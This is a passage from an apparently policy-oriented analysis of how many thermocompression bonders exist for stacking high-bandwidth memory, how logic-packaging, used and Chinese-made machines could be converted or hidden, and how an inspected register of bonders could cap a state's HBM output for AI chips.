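The steps before stacking can limit output too. In 2024 TrendForce forecast that Micron would process only about 20,000 HBM wafers a month, half of what the industry had expected. The Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* gave the main reason as Micron's inexperience with through-silicon vias, which more bonders would not have fixed. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* reported that by early 2026 the major makers were expanding their via capacity, partly by converting flash memory plants. The same analysis forecast that delays to AI chips and existing stocks of memory would slow the growth of HBM shipments, so demand may have been the limit for a time.

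Evidence on testing is thinner. *South Korean suppliers win HBM4 tester orders from SK Hynix* (Wang, 2026) reports that two suppliers received 247.8 billion won in orders for HBM4 wafer testers in 2026. That is more than five times the value of SK hynix's June order for Hanmi bonders. SK hynix apparently needed much more testing capacity for HBM4, but testers may simply cost more for the same output.

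Bonding could still become the limit. Micron expected to reach about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, roughly double its 2025 level. It would need another 100 to 200 bonders if output per machine did not improve. Hanmi sold only about 113 HBM bonders to all its customers in the first nine months of the year, so Micron must be getting more from each machine, buying heavily from other makers, or building up wafer capacity faster than it can stack the dies. Hanmi's warning of a bonder shortage from 2027, which Hsiao reported, is at least plausible for Micron.

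When a company has surplus bonders, the number it has is a poor guide to how much HBM it makes. Samsung probably had at least as many bonders as Micron in 2025, and perhaps three times as many, but the two companies made similar amounts of HBM.

Two kinds of record would narrow the estimates. A dated list of each company's installed bonders, showing which ones are in production, would remove most of the uncertainty about Samsung's fleet. A month of bonder logs from a single production line, with the number of dies placed and hours run, would show whether SK hynix's machines are slow or often idle. If they place 500 dies an hour and rarely stop, the company can raise output only by buying more machines or speeding up the ones it has. If they place 1,000 an hour but stand idle half the time, it could double its output by keeping its existing bonders running.

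## The same machines in other products

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron bought their bonders to stack memory, but perhaps half of the world's TC bonders belong to companies that package processors and other chips. Including or excluding those machines can change a state's ceiling severalfold. The right choice depends on how easily their owners could switch them to HBM, and almost all the published evidence on that comes from the companies that sell the machines.

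### Intel's fleet

According to Patel, Intel owned nearly 300 TC bonders in January 2022 and was placing the largest orders for more. Its new $7 billion packaging plant in Malaysia was supposed to double that number.

Some of Intel's products are hard to make without thermocompression bonding. The Sapphire Rapids server processor has connections 55 µm apart where slivers of silicon join its dies, and 100 µm apart everywhere else. That mixture is easier to bond with thermocompression than in an oven. But such products needed far fewer than 300 machines, and Intel also used its bonders on ordinary packages that it could have made with a flip-chip placer and an oven. An Intel engineer told Patel off the record that the company's processors are so profitable that preventing a few failures is worth more than the extra cost of bonding.

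Intel could therefore free many of these bonders and keep making the same processors. Patel puts the price of an advanced flip-chip placer at about $450,000, and one placer can do the work of at least three TC bonders. A state with a fleet like Intel's could move bonders to memory by buying a few cheap placers and accepting somewhat more failed processors.

Intel may not have reached 600 machines. ASMPT added only about 250 bonders to its total for all customers between February 2021 and December 2025. K&S said on its earnings call that it had 120 in the field in early 2026 (Kulicke & Soffa (2026)). If ASMPT's total is not far above 500, the two companies added at most about 370 machines in those years, and some of those went to SK hynix, foundries and packaging contractors. If Intel had taken another 300, very few would have been left for other customers, unless Besi supplied a large share.

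### Orders for processors since 2025

Other companies now buy TC bonders in large batches for processors. Most of these are chip-to-substrate machines, which attach dies to the small circuit boards inside chip packages. ASMPT won an order for 19 of them in late 2025. On 22 December it announced an order for another 15 from a contractor that packages AI chips for a leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs (ASMPT, 2025). In July 2026 packaging contractors ordered over 50 more, again for AI chips (ASMPT, 2026).

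Chip-to-wafer machines attach dies to an uncut silicon wafer, as HBM bonders do. In June 2026, ASMPT announced a repeat order for eight of these machines from a large company that designs and makes its own chips (ASMPT, 2026). The buyer wanted them for processors used in personal computers and data centres.

These orders total at least 92 machines over nine months or slightly more. Hanmi, the largest maker of HBM bonders, sold an estimated 113 to all its memory customers in the first nine months of 2026.

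K&S's machines are also mostly used for logic chips. The company sold first to an American chipmaker, then to a foundry, and now sells to packaging contractors as well. It shipped its first HBM bonder only in the last quarter of 2025. Excluding the machines ASMPT has sold to memory makers, ASMPT and K&S together have probably supplied more than 500 bonders for other products, nearly as many as the estimated 600 in the world's HBM fleet.

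The balance may be shifting further towards logic. ASMPT expects the market for all TC bonders to exceed $1.6 billion by 2028. If sales of HBM bonders grow as fast as TechInsights expects, they will reach about $580 million by then, or little more than a third of ASMPT's total. ASMPT has an interest in a large forecast, but Kulicke & Soffa (2026) is also preparing for more orders. In its second-quarter results, the company planned to raise its capital spending for the year by only about $10 million, to $22 million, mostly to be able to build up to $400 million of TC bonders a year. That would be about 200 machines at Hanmi's price of about $2 million each.

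Hanmi is moving from memory into logic chips. The Asia Business Daily reported that in March 2026 the company unveiled two "2.5D" bonders, the 40 and the 120. These place processors and finished HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer. Chiang reported that Hanmi was showing five 2.5D systems by October. *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026) describes the new machines as an extension of Hanmi's HBM bonding technology, aimed at the packaging methods of Intel and the foundry TSMC.

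### Other memory, phones and optics

Some thermocompression bonders already stack memory other than HBM. The distributor DKSH attributes rising demand for Hanmi's machines to both HBM and DDR5, the current standard for server and computer memory. Most DDR5 chips hold a single die, but the highest-capacity server modules use stacks of DRAM dies joined by through-silicon vias. Samsung was making such stacked modules by 2015, according to *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*. The stacks are shorter than HBM stacks and have far fewer connections, but a machine that builds them already handles thin memory dies with vias.

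High-bandwidth flash may soon be another product made with these bonders. It stacks flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and is meant to match HBM's bandwidth with 8 to 16 times the capacity. K&S told analysts that it was discussing bonders for high-bandwidth flash with a few customers and expected the product to reach the market around 2027. A factory making it would have a legitimate reason to own machines that stack thin memory dies, so an inspector would have to check whether the dies were flash or DRAM.

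Phones are an older use of thermocompression bonders. Patel reports that Samsung, Qualcomm and Huawei tried them for packages that put DRAM on top of a phone's processor, and that the contractors Amkor and ASE did the work for Qualcomm and Huawei. Those bonders differed from the ones Intel had helped to design. More recently, packaging contractors chose K&S's chip-to-substrate bonders for both mobile devices and AI chips, according to 3D InCites' *fluxless thermo-compression*.

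ASMPT offers TC bonders for co-packaged optics, which puts the parts that send data as light next to the processor. The line between TC bonders and other die bonders is unclear in optics. ASMPT also markets the AFCPlus, a precise die bonder for lasers and light detectors, to customers who need thermocompression or chip-on-wafer bonding. A rule that covered every machine capable of thermocompression would also cover the AFCPlus.

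### How the machines differ

Thermocompression bonders differ mainly in what they place the die on. A chip-to-substrate machine carries boards through on strips or trays. A chip-to-wafer machine holds a silicon wafer up to 300 mm across, which may contain interposers or, for HBM, base dies. An HBM bonder is a chip-to-wafer machine that stacks twelve or sixteen dies on the same spot.

Chip-to-wafer and chip-to-substrate bonders share many parts. When Kulicke & Soffa introduced its chip-to-wafer bonder in 2015, it described that machine and its earlier chip-to-substrate model as having "a common platform", with the same advanced bond head design. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* lists the company's bonders as "field configurable" for strips, separate boards or wafers, which implies that a customer can have the machine changed over in its own factory. Besi specifies a single machine for strips, trays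 and 300 mm wafers.

The table compares what HBM requires with what vendors offer on machines that also do other work.

| Feature | What HBM needs | What vendors specify | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing surface | 300 mm wafer of base dies | Strips, trays or wafers (Besi, ASMPT) | Wafer holder and loader |
| Die size | About 11 mm across | 2–16 mm (Besi); 1–20 mm (semiconductor.directory, for K&S) | Bond tool of the right size |
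| Die thickness | About 30–50 µm | 50 µm, thinner on request (Besi) | Ejector and pick-up tools for thin dies |
| Force | Low with flux, higher with film | 3–250 newtons (Besi); 0.1–300 (Eitan) | Probably none |
| Accuracy | About 2 µm now, tighter for later stacks | 2 µm (Besi) | None for current 12-high stacks |
| Flux | Dipping station for MR-MUF | Optional (Besi) | Add the station if missing |
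| Software | Stacking, with settings for each layer | Included (Besi) | New recipes |

A bonder's category is a poor guide to how thin a die it can handle. Die thickness looks like a more serious obstacle than force or accuracy to using processor bonders for HBM, because processor dies are usually much thicker than memory dies. But K&S's 2016 slides already listed a chip-to-substrate bonder that handled dies down to 35 µm, with 30 µm planned by the end of that year, which is as thin as the dies TrendForce reported for 16-high HBM4. For the newer K&S chip-to-wafer model, semiconductor.directory lists a die thickness of 75 µm.

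The stacking process affects which machines would be easiest to convert. ASMPT developed its early bonders for flux, so a machine from that line may already have most of what a bonder needs for Advanced MR-MUF. Stacking with film requires a laminator and tools that can pick up a sticky die without damaging the film, but no dipping station.

Accuracy could become a stronger barrier to using older logic machines for high-bandwidth memory. They might not reach the 0.8 µm that Eitan expects of the next bonders, though they could still build 12-high stacks.

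### What a conversion would take

A chip-to-wafer bonder used for processors would need the least work to convert to high-bandwidth memory, because it already handles wafers. The owner would mainly have to fit tools for smaller, thinner dies and develop a bonding recipe.

A chip-to-substrate bonder would need a way to hold wafers, but not necessarily an automatic loader. Operators load wafers by hand on Besi's standard machine, and automatic loading is optional. A wafer of about 500 base dies needs 6,000 placements for 12-high stacks, which takes six hours at 1,000 dies an hour. If an operator spent ten minutes changing this wafer, the machine would lose less than 3% of its output. Besi's machine changes the wafers of memory dies automatically, from a cassette that holds up to 25.

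The owner might avoid wafers by cutting the base dies apart first and fixing them to a tray. Besi's trays measure up to 260 by 125 mm, enough for well over a hundred base dies. Chip-to-substrate machines have built memory stacks before. K&S's slides describe how manufacturers used them for the Hybrid Memory Cube, Micron's early competitor to HBM, and mention HBM as a possible future use. But those cubes were shorter and simpler than today's HBM, and a modern stack built on a tray might warp more or be harder to mould.

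ASMPT's newest chip-to-substrate machines are harder to judge. They handle large "compound dies", made of several chips joined together, and ASMPT does not say whether the same heads can hold a die as small as 11 mm across. Until someone tests one of these machines, an inspector could not safely assume that it is useless for HBM.

None of these vendor descriptions gives the price of a conversion, the time it takes or the yield afterwards. Vendors benefit from making a machine sound adaptable, and "field configurable" may apply only to recent models or to machines bought with the right options.

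K&S's move into HBM suggests that qualification (proving that a machine works in production) takes longer than fitting parts. The company shipped its first HBM bonder to a memory maker's American factory in the last quarter of 2025 and expected volume production in its 2027 financial year, which began around October 2026. The gap was at least nine months, even though the machine was sold for HBM and its maker was experienced. The disagreement over whether SK hynix's 2024 ASMPT bonders worked for 12-high HBM3E also suggests that qualification can be difficult.

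A state in a hurry might accept poor results, as CXMT has done with HBM3E, and a converted bonder could produce some working stacks long before a commercial customer would approve the machine. To estimate the upper limit on production, inspectors should assume that a converted machine runs as fast as a purpose-built one unless tests show otherwise. Besi quotes a single maximum of 1,000 dies an hour for its machine, with no separate figures for boards and wafers.

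### Fifty HBM machines and 200 others

Suppose a state has 50 bonders that stack HBM and 200 that package other products. At 1,000 dies an hour for 7,000 hours a year, each machine could make about 583,000 twelve-high stacks annually. The table shows how the state's maximum HBM output rises as it converts some of the 200, first if the converted machines run at full speed and then if they run at half speed.

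| Machines converted | Ceiling if they run at full speed | Ceiling if they run at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 million stacks a year | 29 million |
| 20 (a tenth) | 41 million | 35 million |
| 100 (half) | 88 million | 58 million |
| 200 (all) | 146 million | 88 million |

If only a tenth of the 200 machines used for other products can be converted to HBM, including them raises the production ceiling by 40%. If half can, the ceiling triples. Inspectors who don't know the share have to assume all 200 can be converted, which makes the ceiling five times as high as for the HBM machines alone. These ratios stay the same if every machine is faster, so the uncertainty about conversion multiplies the uncertainty about speed.

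Conversion takes time, so the ceiling for the first year could be lower. If 100 machines were out of use for six months during conversion, they would add 29 million stacks that year instead of 58 million. Inspectors could use a lower figure only if they knew when conversion began, because a state might have prepared the tools and recipes in advance.

The share of the 200 machines that could be converted to stack memory matters much less for a small secret programme, because one would be enough. One converted machine running at half speed could make about 290,000 stacks in a year, nearly six times the 50,000 that a hidden data centre of 10,000 H100s would need.

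Leaving the 200 out of the count would give a ceiling of 29 million, but the state could exploit the omission by declaring new HBM bonders as machines for server memory or processor packaging, which would remove them from the calculation. The 2.5D category would be especially easy to misuse because 2.5D lines normally handle finished HBM stacks. An inspector who found HBM beside one of those machines could not tell from that alone whether the machine had built the stacks or was only attaching them to processors.

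### Which machines to count

Counting every TC bonder would close that gap, but the count needs a sensible lower limit. For example, NIST, the American standards institute, has a laboratory bonder that can do thermocompression. It places dies to within 1 µm, but it takes wafers only up to 150 mm and presses with at most 400 grams of force, about 4 newtons. Registering every such bench tool would create a lot of work for very little protection.

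Speed is a better cut-off than the product a machine was sold for. To make 50,000 12-high stacks in 7,000 hours, a machine must place about 86 dies an hour, or one every 42 seconds. A register could exempt machines that are clearly slower than this, which probably include most hand-operated bench tools, provided no owner has many of them. All production TC bonders with published speeds are well above this rate.

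Even a rule this broad would miss some machines that can be converted into TC bonders later. In DirectIndustry's *NEW*, K&S advertises a modular design that lets customers upgrade some flip-chip and fan-out machines to thermocompression (fan-out is a way of packaging chips without a conventional circuit board). A state could buy the machine first and the heated bond head later, so the register would have to include upgradeable models or record sales of the upgrade parts.

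Counting only the models that can stack on wafers would be simpler, and it would cover HBM bonders while leaving out many of the machines that packaging contractors use. But where makers offer one platform for both kinds of work, whether a machine counted would depend on which options its owner had installed on the day of the inspection. A rule covering every model that could be fitted with wafer handling would include most of ASMPT's and Besi's machines anyway, and it would still miss memory stacks built on trays. Leaving a model out would work only if independent engineers had tried and failed to convert it to stack on wafers.

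The third choice is to count all production bonders and check on site what each one is used for. Inspectors would treat every machine as an HBM bonder until they confirmed that it was used for something else. In the example, if they could confirm that 190 of the 200 other machines were packaging only processors, the ceiling would fall from 146 million stacks to 35 million. This is the only one of the three rules that accounts for convertible machines without making the ceiling uselessly high. It also gives the owner a reason to cooperate, since each confirmed machine lowers the state's apparent capacity.

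This rule is also the most demanding. If each of the 200 machines spent 1% of its working hours on HBM, about 70 hours a year, together they could build nearly 1.2 million stacks. Occasional visits would probably miss that, so inspectors would need a continuous record of what the machines had bonded. They would also need access to factories that make no memory, including those of packaging contractors whose customers want to keep unreleased processors secret.

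## What a count would miss

A register can describe every listed machine correctly and still omit others. At 1,000 dies an hour, one missing bonder could make enough memory in a year for a hidden data centre of more than 100,000 H100s. Eighteen could match the low estimate of Micron's 2025 output. One and eighteen missing machines are therefore useful benchmarks for judging how much each gap matters.

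Inspectors could miss a bonder because its owner moved it, or because its maker sold it before the register began or never reported it. Even if they found every TC bonder, they could still miss stacks that a factory built on another kind of machine.

### How easily a bonder moves

TC bonders are small for chip-making equipment. The K&S model listed in semiconductor.directory is 2.75 m long, 1.86 m deep and 2.19 m tall, about the size of a garden shed. Besi's newest TC bonder weighs about 7.8 tons, according to its specification, *9800 TC next*. It places up to 2,500 dies an hour if each bond takes one second, so one machine could in principle build nearly 1.5 million 12-high stacks a year. It may not suit memory yet, because it takes dies from trays. HBM dies usually come on taped wafers, and Besi lists pick-up from those as a planned feature.

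The table compares these machines with a lithography machine. It includes ASMPT's Nova Plus, a heated-head die bonder not sold for HBM, because Semiconductor Directory's *Nova Plus* gives details that the makers of HBM bonders mostly leave out.

| Machine | Use | Floor area | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi Datacon 8800 TC advanced | TC bonder | 1.9 m² | n/a |
| ASMPT Nova Plus | Die bonder with heated head | 2.7 m² | 2.1 tons |
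| K&S APAMA PLUS-W | TC bonder | 5.1 m² | n/a |
| Besi 9800 TC next | TC bonder | 6.1 m² | 7.8 tons |
| ASML High-NA | Lithography for the finest logic circuits | n/a | 150 tons |

Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking lithography machines could prevent covert chip production for years. Their argument depends partly on how hard those machines are to move, so it does not apply to bonders, which an ordinary lorry can carry. The first High-NA machine, ASML's most advanced extreme-ultraviolet lithography model, travelled in 250 crates and took 250 engineers six months to install, an ASML spokesperson told the Taipei Times (2024). Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the same figures for the later production version and a price of about $380 million. One High-NA machine weighs as much as nineteen of Besi's newest bonders and costs as much as 190 of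 Hanmi's.

A bonder needs a cleanroom. Besi specifies ISO class 5 for its TC next bonder, which allows about 3,500 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air, but notes that it has not yet proven this in production. Many other industries use air that clean, so a cleanroom of this class is weak evidence of memory stacking.

Electricity records are unlikely to help inspectors find bonders either. Makers do not appear to publish how much electricity an HBM bonder uses. The Nova Plus runs on a 400-volt three-phase supply and compressed air at 5 bar, both of which are ordinary in a factory. By contrast, the chips alone in a data centre with 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, so electricity records can help inspectors find one.

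Delivery is quick. SK hynix's contract for 14 or 15 Hanmi machines ran for 86 days, from 8 June to 2 September 2026, according to 장 (2026), in *한미반도체, SK하이닉스와 442억원 규모 HBM4용 TC본더 공급 계약*. 장 gives no separate time for installation, but if the contract period included it, installing the whole batch probably took much less than 86 days, since Hanmi also had to build at least some of the machines in that time. Getting a new type of bonder into volume production takes longer, as K&S's first HBM machine showed, but a second copy of a working bonder should need less testing than the first.

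### The second-hand trade

Dealers sell used bonders. CAE Online's *Used TORAY FC 3000L2 #293672227 for sale* advertises a Toray flip-chip bonder built in 2015. One listing doesn't show how large the trade is, and no public source appears to report how many such machines are sold or at what price.

The listing's technical description is too vague to show whether that model could stack memory, but a related one, the Toray FC3000W, probably could. C2MI, a Canadian microelectronics research centre, has one. *Toray FlipChip Bonder*, C2MI's description of the machine, lists thermocompression up to 450 °C, die stacking, placement on 300 mm wafers and the use of non-conductive film. The machine places dies to within 2 µm, as current 12-high stacks require. The quoted cycle of two seconds per die works out at 1,800 dies an hour, though a full bond would take longer.

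Samsung may become the largest source of used bonders. It bought many of its early bonders from Toray and Shinkawa, and it could sell them, scrap them or move them to other work as it replaces them. If supply falls short from 2027, as Hanmi told Hsiao it might, buyers will have more reason to look for used machines.

An old bonder running at 300 dies an hour, the low end of what the industry managed in 2014, could make 175,000 12-high stacks in a year. This assumes it can handle dies thin enough for a modern stack, and many old machines may not. An inspector would still have to trace each resale, because one untraced machine could support a small programme. A great many machines sold through dealers would have to go untraced before they mattered as much as a fourth HBM producer.

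### What could reveal a hidden line

A bonder needs a steady supply of memory dies. Running one at 1,000 dies an hour for a year takes 7 million good dies, or about 20,000 wafers at 350 good dies each. That is roughly 1,700 wafers a month, or 1% of what SK hynix could process for HBM in October 2025. Poor yields would make a hidden line easier to notice because it would need more wafers. If the yield were as low as CXMT's and all the losses came before stacking, the same line would need 3,900 to 5,800 wafers a month.

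Only a few companies can supply those wafers, and a new one takes years to establish. CXMT, for example, grew out of a venture that its founder, Zhu, and the city of Hefei launched in 2016, according to SemiAnalysis. It started with technology from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and has only now reached trial output of HBM3E. Inspectors looking for hidden stacking could therefore start with the few existing DRAM plants and ask where their wafers go.

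Checking for missing wafers works much better for a large line than for a small one. A data centre of 10,000 H100s would need 50,000 stacks, which take about 1,700 wafers. SK hynix processes that many in about eight hours. A plant that loses 30% of its dies cannot account for its output closely enough to show that so few wafers are missing. A line with eighteen bonders would use about 30,000 wafers a month, and a gap of that size would be hard to explain.

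Staff are another clue, because a maker that sends people to work on its machines knows where those machines are. Hanmi had about 60 support engineers at SK hynix when it recalled them in April 2025, according to TrendForce. SK hynix had perhaps 120 to 150 Hanmi bonders from its big orders, or about two for every engineer, though some of the engineers may have been installing new machines. Hanmi also runs support offices at Cheongju and Icheon, where SK hynix has factories, and has a team of equipment specialists called Silver Phoenix, 박 reports. But a line with one or two bonders needs only a handful of people, and a state could train its own.

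Bonders also need replacement heaters, tools and other parts that wear out, and regular shipments of these parts to an address with no declared machines would be suspicious. No maker appears to publish how often the parts fail, so it is unclear how soon a production line would stop if its supply were cut off.

Besides bonders, a hidden factory would need grinders, a laminator or an oven, a moulding press and testers. The finished stacks are no use until someone packages them with processors, which requires logic dies and another set of machines. Any of these needs could reveal the factory, though much of the equipment is common in other kinds of chip packaging.

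Together, these signs make it seriously risky for a state to run a hidden line of eighteen bonders, but they offer much less protection against a line of one or two.

### Machines sold before a register began

Every TC bonder in use today was sold with no register to record the sale. There are well over 1,000 of them, including about 600 for HBM. If inspectors found 98% of 1,000 bonders, they would miss 20, which is more than Micron's low estimate.

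Some bonders don't belong to any customer. Hanmi's third factory has a cleanroom where it can assemble and test about 50 machines at a time, according to Evertiq's *Hanmi opens new plant to boost output of dual TC bonders*. Makers also lend out demonstration machines. A list of what memory companies own would leave these out, so inspectors would have to count at the makers' factories too.

The most important past sales are those to China. Hanmi supplied TC bonders to Chinese customers in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025), which cites the Korean newspaper New Daily. Neither gives the number sold. In April 2025 TrendForce cited another Korean report that Chinese orders for bonders were rising as production of HBM2, a much older generation, expanded.

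Hanmi's accounts limit the number only loosely. If HBM bonders made up 74% of its sales in 2024, they brought in about 414 billion won. SK hynix's orders up to June 2024 came to 358.7 billion won. The remaining 55 billion would buy 18 to 23 machines for all other customers, including Micron and those in China. But Micron alone reportedly took "dozens" that year. Some of SK hynix's machines probably arrived in 2025, or bonders made up more than 74% of sales. Raising that share by ten percentage points would add 56 billion won, or about 20 machines.

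Sales revenue therefore cannot show whether China bought two or thirty bonders in 2024. Thirty bonders, each handling 1,000 dies an hour, could make 17.5 million stacks a year if China had enough good dies. It almost certainly does not at CXMT's present yields. Hanmi's delivery records could show how many bonders China bought, but the company has not published them.

### Whether Hanmi stopped selling to China

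In May 2025, EE Times China reported that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping TC bonders. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) repeated this as a rumour, along with speculation that the US was about to tighten its export controls.

No public source appears to settle whether the shipments stopped. In November 2025, New Daily still described China's memory boom as an opportunity for Hanmi. In March 2026, Hanmi showed its 2.5D and Wide TC bonders for the first time at a trade fair in Shanghai, The Asia Business Daily reported. The choice of venue may mean Hanmi was still interested in the Chinese market, but it doesn't establish that Hanmi sold any machines there, and the 2.5D models are used to package processors.

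CXMT's trial output of HBM3E is better evidence that China has working bonders, though it doesn't show who made them. The bonders could be Hanmi machines from 2024, later purchases from Hanmi or someone else, machines bought for other products, or Chinese-made machines. A halt in May 2025 would have left China with however many Hanmi bonders it already had.

### Bonders made in China

PrecisioNext, which sells a series of TC bonders called Loong, is the Chinese maker that appears most often in reports about HBM. In May 2025 EE Times China described it as the country's only contender, unproven in mass production and limited to processes such as TC-NCF. By that October, according to Photonics Online (2025), PrecisioNext had added a fluxless model for HBM and other products, and said it had made prototypes for more than ten customers.

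PrecisioNext's clearest public result is in processor packaging. *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough*, a Journal of Cyber Policy article that reads like a company announcement, reports that a Loong bonder completed a test of CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting processors and finished HBM stacks on an interposer. As of early December 2026, no public source appears to show a PrecisioNext machine stacking HBM in volume.

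According to the same announcement, the Loong's throughput is 25% higher than that of foreign competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement's other figures. The bond head heats at 150 °C a second and cools at 50 °C a second, so going from 100 °C to 300 °C and back takes at least 5.3 seconds. Besi's older Datacon needs three seconds. The claim could still be true if the Loong has more heads or the comparison uses a process with little cooling.

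However, a slow bonder would be enough for a small programme. If handling adds two seconds to the 5.3 seconds per die, one Loong head could place about 490 dies an hour and build 290,000 12-high stacks a year. Two heads could build enough stacks in a year for a data centre of 100,000 H100s. The difficulty for such a state is getting the machine to work on thin memory dies at all, and once it had done so, it could build more machines.

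Chinese-made tools account for about 23% of what Chinese chip factories spend on new machines and 35% of the machines installed, according to a Chinese research firm cited in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). Those shares cover every kind of tool. They are probably lower for bonders, since New Daily lists packaging among the fields where Chinese toolmakers still lag.

Know-how can also spread without anyone selling a whole machine. South Korean prosecutors have charged a former SEMES employee over 12 spin chucks, parts of a wafer-cleaning machine, that allegedly went to a firm set up by another former SEMES researcher. SEMES also makes bonders, though the case did not involve them.

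The list of makers is not fixed elsewhere either. DIGITIMES's *Micraft System Plus Unveils Proprietary Thermo-Compression Bonder, Expands into Advanced Packaging Market* reports a new TC bonder from a company absent from all the market rankings. It also names Shibaura, which is not in TechInsights' top four, among the established makers investing in the technology. Inspectors using last year's list of suppliers would overlook both companies.

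Domestic production is the hardest of these gaps to close. Foreign makers' records can show how many bonders a country has imported, but not how many it has built. The country would have to declare its bonder factories and admit inspectors. Otherwise the ceiling would not be firm, since a factory that can build one bonder a month could add eighteen in a year and a half.

### Stacks made without a TC bonder

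This gap may already exist for shorter stacks. SK hynix built HBM3 stacks of up to eight dies with its original MR-MUF process, which needs accurate placement but little heat or force from the bonder. Eight dies are enough for the H100, whose stacks each hold 16 gigabytes, or eight 16-gigabit dies.

Some machines outside the thermocompression (TC) category place dies very accurately. The Nova Plus, for example, is accurate to 1 µm and takes three to five seconds per die. At five seconds, it could place enough dies for 630,000 8-high stacks a year. Its published specification doesn't give a minimum die thickness, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on memory. The process is also difficult to copy and doesn't work for 12-high stacks.

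So it is reasonably safe to assume that every stack 12-high or taller needs a TC bonder today, but doubtful that every 8-high stack does. Inspectors worried about H100-class chips would also have to consider other precise die bonders, which would make the register much longer.

Hybrid bonding would also remove the need for TC bonders in tall stacks. It leaves almost no gap between dies, so more fit into the same height. Some in the industry expected HBM4 to require it, until the standards body JEDEC relaxed the height limit to 775 µm, leaving enough room for bumps, as Evertiq reported. Samsung is now setting up a production line with about 50 hybrid bonders at its Pyeongtaek campus for HBM and logic chips, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026). Deliveries should begin around the end of 2026, though in July Samsung was still negotiating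 with Besi, its preferred supplier, over changes to the machines. SK hynix received a hybrid bonder from Hanwha Semitech for evaluation in April.

Fifty machines would be a large omission. Even at 300 dies an hour each, fifty machines working only on HBM could build about 8.8 million 12-high stacks a year, not far below the low estimate of Micron's 2025 output. China may eventually make its own hybrid bonders. ETNews reported in September 2026 that the toolmakers NAURA, AMEC and Hwatsing were adapting their wafer-processing technology to hybrid bonding.

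### How long a TC-only count would cover most HBM

Forecasts of hybrid bonding have been unreliable. A Korean newspaper, cited by TrendForce, predicted that Samsung would begin trial production of hybrid-bonded HBM4 by the end of 2025 and that SK hynix would adopt the method for the next version, HBM4E. Both companies have since kept thermocompression for HBM4. Samsung now expects large-scale production with hybrid bonding around 2030, according to The Elec, or 2029, according to another Korean report. The first product to need hybrid bonding will probably be the memory for Feynman, the generation of Nvidia chips due after Rubin Ultra.

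Equipment makers are planning for a similar delay. Li, in *Hanmi's HBM4 tools go live*, links Hanmi's postponed entry into hybrid bonding to 2029. Chiang reports that Hanmi plans to launch its Wide TC Bonder in 2027, which would make little sense if it expected memory makers to abandon thermocompression soon afterwards. Eitan writes that HBM should move towards hybrid bonding but offers ASMPT's plasma-assisted TC bonder as the next step. Both companies make money from TC bonders, so their plans may be biased towards continued use of them. But the memory makers' own schedules also suggest a delay. SK hynix expects to need a new technique only above 20 layers.

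A register of TC bonders alone would therefore probably cover most HBM production until about 2030, and possibly somewhat longer. Samsung had a third of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so even if it switched completely, more than half of the world's HBM would probably still pass through TC bonders until SK hynix or Micron followed. The existing machines would also keep making older products for some years.

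But a ceiling fails as soon as a state has a few uncounted machines, so covering most HBM is not enough. A register of only TC bonders could therefore be out of date in 2027, when the first of Samsung's 50 hybrid bonders may be running. Hybrid bonders are still few and expensive (about 6 billion won each for Besi's according to The Elec, more than 10 billion according to Kwak), so adding them to the register now would take far less work than tracing them in 2030.

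## How a register of bonders would work

A register would record where every production TC bonder is, who owns it and what it is making, from the day it leaves the factory until its owner destroys it. The world has well over 1,000 of these machines, few enough to follow one by one. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million frontier AI chips. But the register has to be very accurate, because one missing bonder could make the memory for a hidden data centre.

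### The opening count

On an agreed date, every company, laboratory and dealer that owns a bonder would declare it. The declaration would give the machine's maker, model, serial number and address, its number of bond heads, and the product and process it is running. Bonder makers would declare the finished machines at their own sites and any they have lent to customers.

Inspectors would check these declarations against the makers' shipment records. Suppose the makers delivered 60 bonders to a country and its companies declare 57. The other three may have been scrapped, resold abroad or hidden. At 1,000 dies an hour, the three could make 1.75 million 12-high stacks a year, so inspectors would have to trace each one. An owner who wanted to hide an imported machine would need its maker, usually a foreign company, to falsify a record as well.

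Declarations are useful even when they are false. Baker points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that they force a cheating state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria, for example, told nuclear inspectors that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

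A serial number on a metal plate is weak proof of identity, because an owner could move the plate to a broken machine and take the working one away. Scher and Thiergart make the same criticism of basic serial numbers on AI chips. Inspectors could add a tag that breaks when removed, and photograph hard-to-copy marks on the frame. They could also ask the owner to run the machine on test dies, which would show whether it works and how fast it is.

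Each bond head needs its own number too. Otherwise, a factory could buy faster heads as spare parts and raise its output without changing its entry in the register.

### Keeping the list current

After the opening count, owners and makers would report each change as it happened.

| Event | Who reports it | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| New machine | Maker before shipment, buyer on arrival | Both reports give the same serial numbers |
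| Sale or move | Old owner and new owner | The machine is at its new address |
| New or faster bond head | Maker and owner | The machine's new speed, and where the old head went |
| New product or process | Owner | What the machine is now bonding |
| Scrapping | Owner | Destruction of the machine and its heads |

Makers would have to give notice before a machine leaves the factory, because annual reports could miss a large order for months.

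Requiring each machine to stay at an address for a minimum time would also help. Otherwise, an owner who couldn't present a machine could say it had just been moved. Baker suggests this rule for AI chips, which storage sites would have to keep for a set time before sending them on.

Baker proposes that inspectors watch the scrapping, with unattended cameras as a second check. The alternative, storing old chips until they are obsolete, works poorly for bonders because even a slow machine from 2014 might still make enough stacks to matter.

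### Visits and missing machines

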